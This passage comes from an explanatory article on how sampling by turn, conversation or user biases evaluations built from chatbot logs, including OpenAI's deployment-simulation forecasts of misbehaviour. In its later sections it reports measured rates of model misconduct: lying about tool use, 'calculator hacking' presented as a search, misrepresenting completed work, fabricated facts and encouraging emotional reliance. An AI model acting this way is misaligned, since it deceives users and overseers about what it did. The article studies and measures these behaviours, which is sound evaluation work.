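The groups also talk about different things. A larger share of high-activity users' conversations were about programming (8.9%, versus 5.1% for low-activity users) and creative writing (6.4% versus 3.5%). A smaller share were about travel (1.2% versus 3.2%) and general questions about computers and electronics (5.6% versus 9.5%). Prompts drawn at random from such a log would therefore contain more programming and less travel than the typical user's conversations.

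### Whether heavy users have learned to do better

Practice seems to explain little of the gap between light and heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Besides the small rise in completion already mentioned, users' messages became 6–10% more complex, and they used the AI for roughly 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects. Differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as these changes within individuals.

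Overall use of Copilot changed about three times as much as individual users' habits did. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49% over the six months, mainly because people who joined later used the service differently. The difference between heavy and light users therefore seems to come more from the kind of user than from experience, so waiting for light users to gain experience will not close the gap. A log can also go out of date as newcomers arrive, even if nobody's habits change.

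Evidence from other services is more consistent with users improving through practice. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with its model Claude from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Anthropic thinks people may get better with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people with poor results may have left. The study also measures time since sign-up rather than amount of use, and some people with old accounts may hardly use them.

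Long-term WildChat users changed too. Zhu and colleagues found that these users' twentieth requests were less often bare, and more often supplied context, than their first. Each person's phrasing also became more consistent over time, which fits Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that habits are stable.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is cumulative, so it would not fall even if people did fewer kinds of task each month. The increase in messages matters more here, because it means a person's share of a log can grow even when the way they use the service stays the same.

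### WildChat's users resemble heavy users elsewhere

Activity made much less difference in WildChat than on Copilot, as the table shows. One reason may be that a person whose IP address changes appears as several light users, so some heavy users are counted as light. Another is that WildChat's light users have much in common with Copilot's heavy ones. Among light WildChat users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, several times the shares for light Copilot users.

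Hicke and Tomlinson summarised these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when they are identical. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot's low-activity users was 0.34 for users' purposes and 0.28 for subjects. For Copilot's high-activity users, it was 0.26 and 0.19. WildChat is therefore closer to Copilot's heavy users on both measures, though it does not match them. WildChat's website is hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which probably attracts technically experienced people.

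An evaluator who gives every WildChat user equal weight therefore gets the average for an unusual group of users. A comparison with ChatGPT also suggests that this group is unusual. According to *How2Everything* (2026), tutoring and teaching make up 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations but about 7% of those in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Emotional conversations

Heavy users also differ in how they relate to a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the feature's users. Anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 most active users on at least one day joined the heavy group and stayed in it. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for emotional cues, such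 as signs of loneliness or the model calling the user by a pet name.

Every classifier detected its cue more often among the heavy users, and more than twice as often for pet names and a few other cues. Longer conversations may explain part of this, since they give a classifier more chances to trigger. The two groups' survey answers differed only slightly, and only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

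Even among heavy users, though, emotional use was concentrated in a minority. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most classifiers, most of these users showed the emotional cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. A random sample of conversations from this log would make emotional use look more common than it is for the typical user, and a handful of people would supply most of the examples. Heavy users' rates mostly stayed flat or drifted down over the three months of the study, so here too they differed from other users more than they changed.

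Phang and colleagues also analysed the four-week trial, which assigned each of 981 participants one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and either a type of topic to discuss each day or a free choice of topic. Participants who used ChatGPT longest showed more emotional cues, reported more dependence and socialised less. They chose how long to talk, so we cannot conclude from the trial that longer use caused these differences. But the heaviest tenth of users were most often assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which suggests that a model's behaviour can influence who becomes a heavy user. If so, the size bias in one model's log may not carry over to its successor's.

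### Which way the bias runs

With two groups of users, the covariance formula gives the bias from drawing conversations at random as the gap between heavy and light users, multiplied by the difference between heavy users' share of conversations and their share of users. In the invented log, these shares are 53% and 10%, a difference of 43 points. If its heavy users had a summarization completion rate 19.3 points higher than light users, as in Copilot, the per-conversation rate would exceed the per-user rate by 8.2 points. With Copilot's gaps for other tasks, it would be 3.2 points too high for information gathering and 2.0 points too low for website navigation. Hicke and Tomlinson do not publish the real shares for Copilot, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

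A benchmark of task success will therefore tend to give a higher score when it averages over turns or conversations than when it averages over users. The tendency is weaker in WildChat, where most gaps are small. It may reverse for text generation, which grew from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations over the period Hicke and Tomlinson analysed. An evaluator should measure the gap in the log at hand instead of assuming it runs in the same direction as in another service.

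Heavy users are sometimes less experienced than light users. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked job titles to ChatGPT use in 1,764 organisations and found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior colleagues. Junior employees therefore account for a larger share of a company's messages than of its users. If they give the model less precise instructions, the per-turn success rate could understate the average user's success rate.

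Harder work could have the same effect. Johnston and colleagues report that heavy Codex users give it longer and more complex tasks and more often run several agents at once. If an agent fails more often at such tasks, it would look worse in a random sample of its work than it does to the typical user. Neither study reports success rates by level of use, so both explanations remain possible.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to find requests for fiction, including role-play and erotica, among the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release. To reduce the risk of counting the same user twice, they merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts. Fiction made up 34% of conversations, but only 7.1% when they kept one conversation per user. A random sample of conversations therefore overstates the average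 user's interest in fiction almost fivefold.

Two percent of the fiction users, about 200 people at most, produced more than 80% of the fiction, which is over a quarter of all the English conversations. Some of them asked for variations on one story for months. One person returned to the same time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

They also affect other measurements. By Gupta and colleagues' counts, the toxicity filter flagged 35% of fiction conversations and 7% of the rest, for an overall rate of 17%. If those two rates held for light users as well, cutting fiction to its per-user share of 7.1% would lower the overall rate to about 9%. This estimate is rough, because light users may write tamer stories, but it shows how the same kind of size bias that inflates a model's success rate can make its users' conversations look more toxic.

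## Long conversations and where in them a random turn falls

Conversations differ in length just as users differ in activity, so a random turn is more likely to come from a long conversation than from a short one. This is *length-biased sampling*, which is size-biased sampling where the size is a duration or length. If a model answers fifth messages worse than first ones, its score also depends on how far into their conversations the sampled turns fall.

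### The inspection paradox

The standard example of the *inspection paradox* comes from renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with events recurring at random intervals. Suppose half the gaps between buses last 5 minutes and half last 15, for an average of 10. The 15-minute gaps take up three quarters of the day, so a passenger who turns up at a random moment has a 75% chance of arriving during one. The gap around a passenger therefore lasts 12.5 minutes on average, and the average wait is 6.25 minutes, longer than the 5 minutes a passenger might expect from halving the average gap.

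Let $f(x)$ be the density of gap lengths, $F(x)$ the fraction of gaps no longer than $x$, and $m$ the mean gap. By the size-bias formula from the section on heavy users, the gap around a random moment has density $x\,f(x)/m$. The passenger is equally likely to arrive at any point within the gap. In a gap of length $x$, the time $a$ since the last bus therefore has density $1/x$ between 0 and $x$. Averaging over all gaps longer than $a$ gives the density of the elapsed time:

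$$\int_a^\infty \frac{1}{x}\cdot\frac{x\,f(x)}{m}\,dx=\frac{1-F(a)}{m}$$

This density never rises as $a$ grows, because every gap long enough to reach a given minute also includes all the earlier minutes. In the example it is 1/10 per minute for the first five minutes and 1/20 for the next ten.

The time until the next bus has the same distribution as the time since the last one. *The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) gives the average wait as

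$$\frac{m}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2m}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gaps. The first term is the average wait for perfectly regular buses, and the second is the extra wait that irregularity causes. The second term can be as large as the first. *Waiting Time Paradox* (2020) works through exponentially distributed gaps, which arise when the next bus is equally likely to come at any moment, however long ago the last one left. The gap around a passenger is then twice the mean gap on average, and the average wait is one whole mean gap.

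### Which turn a random draw picks

In a log, turns take the place of minutes. Let $L$ be the number of turns in a conversation. A log contains as many first turns as it has conversations, as many second turns as it has conversations of at least two turns, and so on. Dividing the number of $k$-th turns by the number of all turns gives the chance that a random turn is the $k$-th of its conversation:

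$$P(\text{position}=k)=\frac{P(L\ge k)}{E[L]}$$

This is the discrete version of $(1-F(a))/m$. Because it only counts turns, it holds exactly in any log, whatever determines the lengths.

In the invented log, 90 of the 190 conversations have two turns and the other 100 have eight. A random turn therefore has a 19% chance of being a first turn, a 19% chance of being a second, and a 10% chance of being at each position from third to eighth. The average position is 3.9.

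An evaluator could also take only first turns, as K-Bench does, or only the last turn of each conversation, to judge how it ended.

| Draw (invented log) | Average position | From an 8-turn conversation | Fifth turn or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random turn | 3.9 | 82% | 41% |
| The first turn of a random conversation | 1.0 | 53% | 0% |
| The last turn of a random conversation | 5.2 | 53% | 53% |

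Suppose failures in the invented log depended only on depth, and the model failed on 1% of first turns, 2% of second turns and so on up to 8%. The failure rate would then be 3.9% in a sample of random turns, 1.0% in a sample of first turns and 5.2% in a sample of last turns.

Last turns are deeper on average than random turns here, but the order can reverse. A last turn's average position is the mean conversation length. A random turn's average position is half the sum of one and the length-biased mean, which is the mean conversation length when each conversation is weighted by its number of turns. Random turns are deeper on average if the coefficient of variation of conversation length is 1 or more.

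For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $1/E[L]$, so the average length alone gives the share of first turns. Based on the averages in the first section, first turns make up 62% of all turns in the public version of WildChat-4.8M, 50% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 22% in ShareChat. An evaluation built on random turns from WildChat therefore mostly measures opening replies.

### How models perform after the first message

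In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this question. They took instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks, including Python functions, database queries and maths word problems, and split each instruction into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts in later turns. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

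The study tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with ten runs for each instruction and setting. Scores averaged 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces than when it received everything at once. Rewording the instruction to split it explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together in a single message.

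Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers.

The drop starts with the second message. In a follow-up described in the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. They chose only complex instructions, and simpler ones might show a more gradual decline.

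If most of the decline in performance occurs between the first turn and the second, the share of first turns in a log matters more than the average depth. Suppose a model fails on 2% of first turns and 10% of all later ones. A random sample of turns would have a failure rate of 5.0% with WildChat's average conversation length, 6.0% with LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 8.3% with ShareChat's. A benchmark of first messages would have a failure rate of 2%.

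Evaluators should not apply the 39% figure directly to a log. Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, and expect real conversations to go worse because real users misunderstand, digress and give up. But they also say models do better when each turn is a separate subtask, and many real conversations work this way. The effect of depth in a given log will depend on how often its users reveal a single task bit by bit.

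### Newer models

The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the experiment on these models and found a 33% drop in accuracy. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with five models and measured the loss in points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B each lost between 19 and 23. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a ranking of models based on first turns may not hold for later turns.

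Users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) wrote conversations in which the user reveals details late, changes details already given, or moves from a related task to the one being tested. Every conversation ends with the same request as the original benchmark, so the original answer still applies. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy when each kind of change occurs twice on its own, and when all three occur twice in the same conversation, which then has up to seven turns.

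| GPT 5.5, accuracy | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Switching tasks did the most damage in maths and database queries, while late details did the most in research. The differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain because the maths column is based on 200 problems, the next two on 100 each and the last on 50. But the table suggests that both what users do in a conversation and how long it lasts matter.

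Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models misread what users want, not that they lack the ability to do the tasks. An experiment by Tack and colleagues partly supports this. When they restated the user's current request in full at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, recovering two thirds of the loss. The remaining gap suggests that the earlier conversation can mislead a model even when the request is clear. If misreading is the main cause, the drop should be smaller for users who write clearly, and the effect of depth will differ between heavy and light users.

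### Depth in real conversations

Scores also fall after the first question in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on threads of questions from real patients and has a judge score each answer out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. The decline isn't due to a change in who is asking, because the first three questions come from the same 238 threads, but follow-up questions may be harder to answer than opening ones.

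The comparison is less reliable after the third question because only 109 threads have a fourth question and 40 have a sixth. The later scores also reflect only threads in which people kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score appears to recover from 42.6 on the third question to 47.9 on the latest ones, but the 95% interval for the second figure is 37.5 to 58.3.

Failure rates can appear to change over the course of a conversation only because later turns come from a different mix of users. In the invented log as originally defined, each user's failure rate is the same on every turn. Yet the overall failure rate is 2.9% on first and second turns and 1% from the third onwards, because only heavy users have longer conversations. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model improves as a conversation goes on. Comparing early and late turns within the same conversations avoids this mistake.

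Developers pay particular attention to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. It also reports that the updated GPT-5 stayed safe more reliably in long conversations than before. In a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

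The two sets contain different cases, so the higher score on long conversations doesn't show that length makes the model safer. OpenAI also selected cases that were likely to cause failures and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. These error rates cannot be averaged with rates from random turns.

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports three tests on the same subject. One uses single messages involving clear risk, and another uses multi-turn scenarios. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, which users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from partway through. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

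| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenario | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models are within 1.5 points of each other on single messages but 55 points apart on continued conversations. An evaluation that used only first messages would have missed almost all the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. As in OpenAI's tests, the cases differ between rows, so depth is only one possible reason the scores differ from row to row.

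Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes a bad conversation hard to turn around. The third test therefore measures how well a new model recovers from an older model's mistakes, rather than how it would have handled the conversation from the start.

### Replies that change a conversation's length

A conversation's length depends partly on the model's replies, because users decide whether to write again after reading each one. Evaluators often treat length as a fixed trait of the conversation, like its language. A complete answer may end a conversation after one turn, while a poor one may lead to three corrections or make the user leave. In Laban and colleagues' simulation, the conversation always stops as soon as the model answers correctly, so better models have shorter conversations.

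The same effect can lower a measured refusal rate. In another invented log of 100 conversations, ten open with a refusal and end there, and the other 90 run for five turns without one. That makes 10 refusals in 460 turns, so the refusal rate is 10% per conversation but 2.2% per turn. The per-turn rate is lower because a random turn seldom comes from a refused conversation, which has only one turn. Sampling only the first or only the last turn of each conversation gives 10%. The next section discusses how often real refusals end a conversation.

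Now suppose an evaluator takes random *prefixes* from this log (conversations cut off after one of the user's messages) and has a new model write the next reply. The new model answers all ten requests that the old one refused. After release, those ten conversations would run for five turns like the rest, and the new model would give an unsafe reply on one in five of their later turns. That makes 8 unsafe replies in 500 turns, or 1.6%. The replay would include none of these, however many prefixes the evaluator drew, because the log has no later turns from those ten conversations.

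The position formula separates what the replay inherits from the old model. Let $q_k$ be the new model's failure rate on $k$-th turns when the old model wrote the earlier replies, and $q'_k$ its rate on $k$-th turns of its own conversations. Then

$$R_{\text{replay}}=\sum_k\frac{P_{\text{old}}(L\ge k)}{E_{\text{old}}[L]}\,q_k$$

$$R_{\text{deployed}}=\sum_k\frac{P_{\text{new}}(L\ge k)}{E_{\text{new}}[L]}\,q'_k$$

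The two can differ because the new model's conversations have different lengths, or because it behaves differently after its own replies than after the old model's.

A change in conversation length alone can create a large gap between a new model's failure rate on a replayed log and its rate after release. Suppose again that the failure rate in the main invented log is 1% on first turns and rises by one percentage point per turn. A new model has the same failure rate at each depth but finishes the heavy users' tasks in four turns instead of eight. Replaying the old log gives a failure rate of 3.9%, but the rate after release would be 2.2%. The replay overstates the rate because it keeps testing the model at depths that its users would seldom reach.

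The model's earlier replies also affect its final one. Li and colleagues took finished conversations from their version of Laban's experiment, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, but many individual results changed. Among conversations marked only right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of code were worth keeping.

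Some of these changes are due to chance. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their most influential edits to single replies three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. But in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the replies raised scores by 36 points more than just regenerating the last reply, so the effect is real, at least in conversations that had gone badly. They swapped a model's replies for a neutral word, so their results do not show how much difference another model's replies would make.

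Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this more directly for OpenAI's models. Their method, *deployment simulation*, forecasts a new model's behaviour in use by replaying logged prefixes through it. They compared GPT-5.4's failure rates on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations with its rates on prefixes from its own. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. That is reassuring for two successive models from one developer, but a larger change in how conversations go could matter more.

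### What simulating further turns could repair

Deployment simulation generates one reply and stops. In the main invented log, a random turn has an average of 2.9 turns before it and 2.9 after it, and a prefix that ends at that turn leaves out the later ones. An evaluator could instead have a second model play the user and let the conversation continue. The new model would then respond to its own earlier replies, and conversations could become shorter or longer than in the log.

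If the evaluator starts simulations from random turns, each 8-turn conversation has eight possible starting points and each 2-turn conversation has only two, so the lengths of the old conversations still affect how likely each is to be sampled. The simulated conversations also begin with the old model's replies. The evaluator can avoid both problems by drawing conversations at random and starting each from its first message. The forecast per-turn failure rate is then total failures divided by total turns in the simulated conversations.

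This only works if the simulated user stops when a real one would. The user in Laban and colleagues' experiment continues until the model answers correctly or there is nothing left to reveal. Tack and colleagues fix the number of turns in advance, and Li and colleagues replay the recorded messages regardless of the model's replies. These designs can show how a model performs at a given depth, but they can't forecast how often its users will reach that depth.

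The ten refused conversations are especially hard to simulate because nobody knows how those users would have continued. The simulator would have to rely on similar requests that the old model answered, and the log contains none if the old model refused all requests of that kind.

An evaluator can first test the simulator on the old model, by starting from the log's first messages and comparing the simulated conversations with the real ones. The share of conversations that reach each turn and the failure rate at that turn should both match. If simulated users stay for seven turns where real users left after two, the simulation replaces the old model's conversation lengths with invented ones. A good match doesn't guarantee that simulated users will react realistically to the new model.

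Simulating further turns may help little when the two models are similar. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, although they acknowledge that a single reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other. Further turns are more likely to be worth simulating when the models differ, for example when the new one refuses much less often or finishes in one reply what used to take several. In those cases, releasing the new model to a small random group of users would show how long its conversations last.

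## Safety rates and red-team prompts drawn from logs

Developers use logs in safety testing to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use and to build red-team sets from prompts that made earlier models fail. Heavy users shift the estimated rate if people who use the model more also tend to see it fail more or less often. They can also supply a large part of a red-team set by trying repeatedly.

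### How OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour

Deployment simulation, introduced in the last section, estimates rates of misbehaviour before a model is released. Williams and colleagues start by drawing user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. The candidate model replies to each message, with the earlier conversation as context, in an environment that imitates ChatGPT, including its tools. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. For each kind, whether newly found or already tracked, the team fixes grading instructions, and GPT-5 Thinking applies them to the new reply only. The share of replies it marks as misbehaviour of that kind is the forecast. After release, the team grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the two rates.

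Real prefixes have the advantage that models seldom classify them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use, and about 200,000 from each of its three predecessors. All came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Enterprise accounts, the programming tool Codex, requests that other software sends to the models, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. These exclusions probably remove much of the heaviest professional and automated use, but they don't remove the differences among ordinary account holders.

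For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about using a tool. They registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and committed to new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

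### What the forecasts got right

The main alternative to a random sample is a set of prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes such a set, called Challenging Prompts, and warns that the set's error rates do not represent average traffic. In Williams and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the challenging prompts about hate, but only 0.038% of its replies to ChatGPT users broke the same policy.

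A set like this might still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, so the set predicted no change. The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

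The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error is 1.5-fold and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4.

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
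| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast. On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

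Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment rather than from the change of prefixes. Williams and colleagues isolated the environment's share by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations and comparing the results with its real rates. The error on calculator hacking came mainly from the environment. They attribute this mostly to software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own system, which they say they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold in a later version. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison.

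The mix of conversations may still change over time, even though the error from prefixes is small. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Changes in ChatGPT's instructions, in who was using it, or in what they used it for could explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic.

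### Why accurate forecasts say little about the typical user

Williams and colleagues report every rate per 100,000 assistant turns rather than per user, before and after release. Heavy users therefore have the same extra weight in the forecast and the outcome, so the two can agree perfectly while both differ from the per-user rate.

Suppose the current model is the one in the invented log, and the candidate is the second invented model from the section on heavy users, which fails on 3% of every user's turns. The simulation forecasts that the per-turn failure rate will rise from 1.7% to 3%, which is correct if people use the new model as they used the old one. But 90 of the 100 users would see fewer failures than before, and the per-user rate would fall from 4.6% to 3%. The forecast is therefore accurate for the service as a whole but misleading if read as a forecast for the typical user.

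Real categories could behave the same way. Emotional reliance, where a model encourages harmful dependence, occurred in 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or about 225 of the 700,000 the team graded. We cannot tell from the per-turn rate alone whether those replies went to 225 people or to 20. Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed more emotional cues than other users, as an earlier section reported, so the average user's rate may well be lower than the per-turn rate.

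The team also can't easily calculate per-user rates afterwards, because it removed account identifiers before the analysis to protect privacy. A developer could attach a rounded count of each user's turns to the sampled prefix before deleting the identifier. The count would let the team reweight the results without revealing whose conversation it was.

The unit may also have changed between publications. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes sampling conversations uniformly and regenerating the last reply of each, but gives the results per 100,000 turns. It estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. The description may just be shorthand for the original method. Taken literally, it produces a different rate, because sampling the last turn of random conversations weights users by their number of conversations rather than their number of turns.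 In the invented log, the current model fails on 2.9% of last turns and 1.7% of all turns.

OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, partly to cancel errors that both share. The comparison removes much of the environment error from the predicted change, but it doesn't remove size bias if the new model improves more for some users than for others, as the candidate does in the invented log.

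### The same test on WildChat

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could stand in for it. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

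The two sides of this comparison differ in more than their source.

| | Recent production data | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations date from | August 2025 to January 2026 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Users agreed to | use of their data to improve models | public release of transcripts |
| Product | ChatGPT with reasoning models and tools | a free website with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Prefix ends at | a random user turn | the last user turn of a random conversation |
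| Users count in proportion to | their turns | their conversations |
| Average error | 1.75-fold | 2.44-fold |

The sampling units therefore did not match, so a heavy user with long conversations has less influence on the WildChat forecast than on the real rate it is meant to predict. The sampled turns also differ in depth, though perhaps not by much. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user turns, so even the last user turn is usually the first or second.

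Size bias could explain some of the gap between 2.44 and 1.75, but the comparison cannot show how much, because other differences could also contribute. People who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Requests from 2023 differ from those of 2026, and the earlier replies in each WildChat prefix come from much older models. A model on a website without tools also has fewer occasions to lie about using them.

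WildChat could help separate these explanations. Regenerating replies at random turns instead of last turns would show how much the sampling unit matters. Averaging the grades by hashed IP address would show the effect of heavy users, without any new replies. Any remaining gap would have to come from the age of the data, consent, the product or differences between the two groups of users.

The product seems to matter most for agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools or works through a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They also report that errors averaged 3.6-fold across all eight conduct categories, including these six. An error factor cannot be less than 1,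 so the two figures must use different kinds of average. A few real or simulated rates close to zero may have inflated the larger figure. WildChat is clearly worse for agentic behaviour, but the factor of 37 is a poor guide to the typical error.

Model rankings seem more robust than rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Petri's scenarios involve no real users, so this agreement suggests that WildChat's heavy users did not distort the ranking much. But newer models tended to score better on both tests, and with differences that large, even a badly weighted sample could produce the right order. Sheahan and Carroll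 also point out that both scores may mainly reflect common failures rather than rare and dangerous ones.

### How users respond to refusals

Safety logs also contain users' reactions to the model, and those reactions affect which turns a sample includes. Kireyev measured whether a refusal makes people less likely to write again. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment.

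A language model judged whether the first reply in each English conversation was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only opening messages with a risk score above 0.01 from OpenAI's moderation filter, because refusals are rare below that.

People who make risky requests often stop after one reply whether or not they are refused, so comparing refused with answered conversations directly would be misleading. Kireyev therefore used the text and risk score of each opening message to predict the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user would continue. Kireyev then gave more weight to answered conversations that resembled refused ones, and estimated how often the refused users would have continued if they had received an answer. For the model Koala-13b, this reduced the apparent loss from 21 percentage points to 3. The method assumes that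 nothing else about a request affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.

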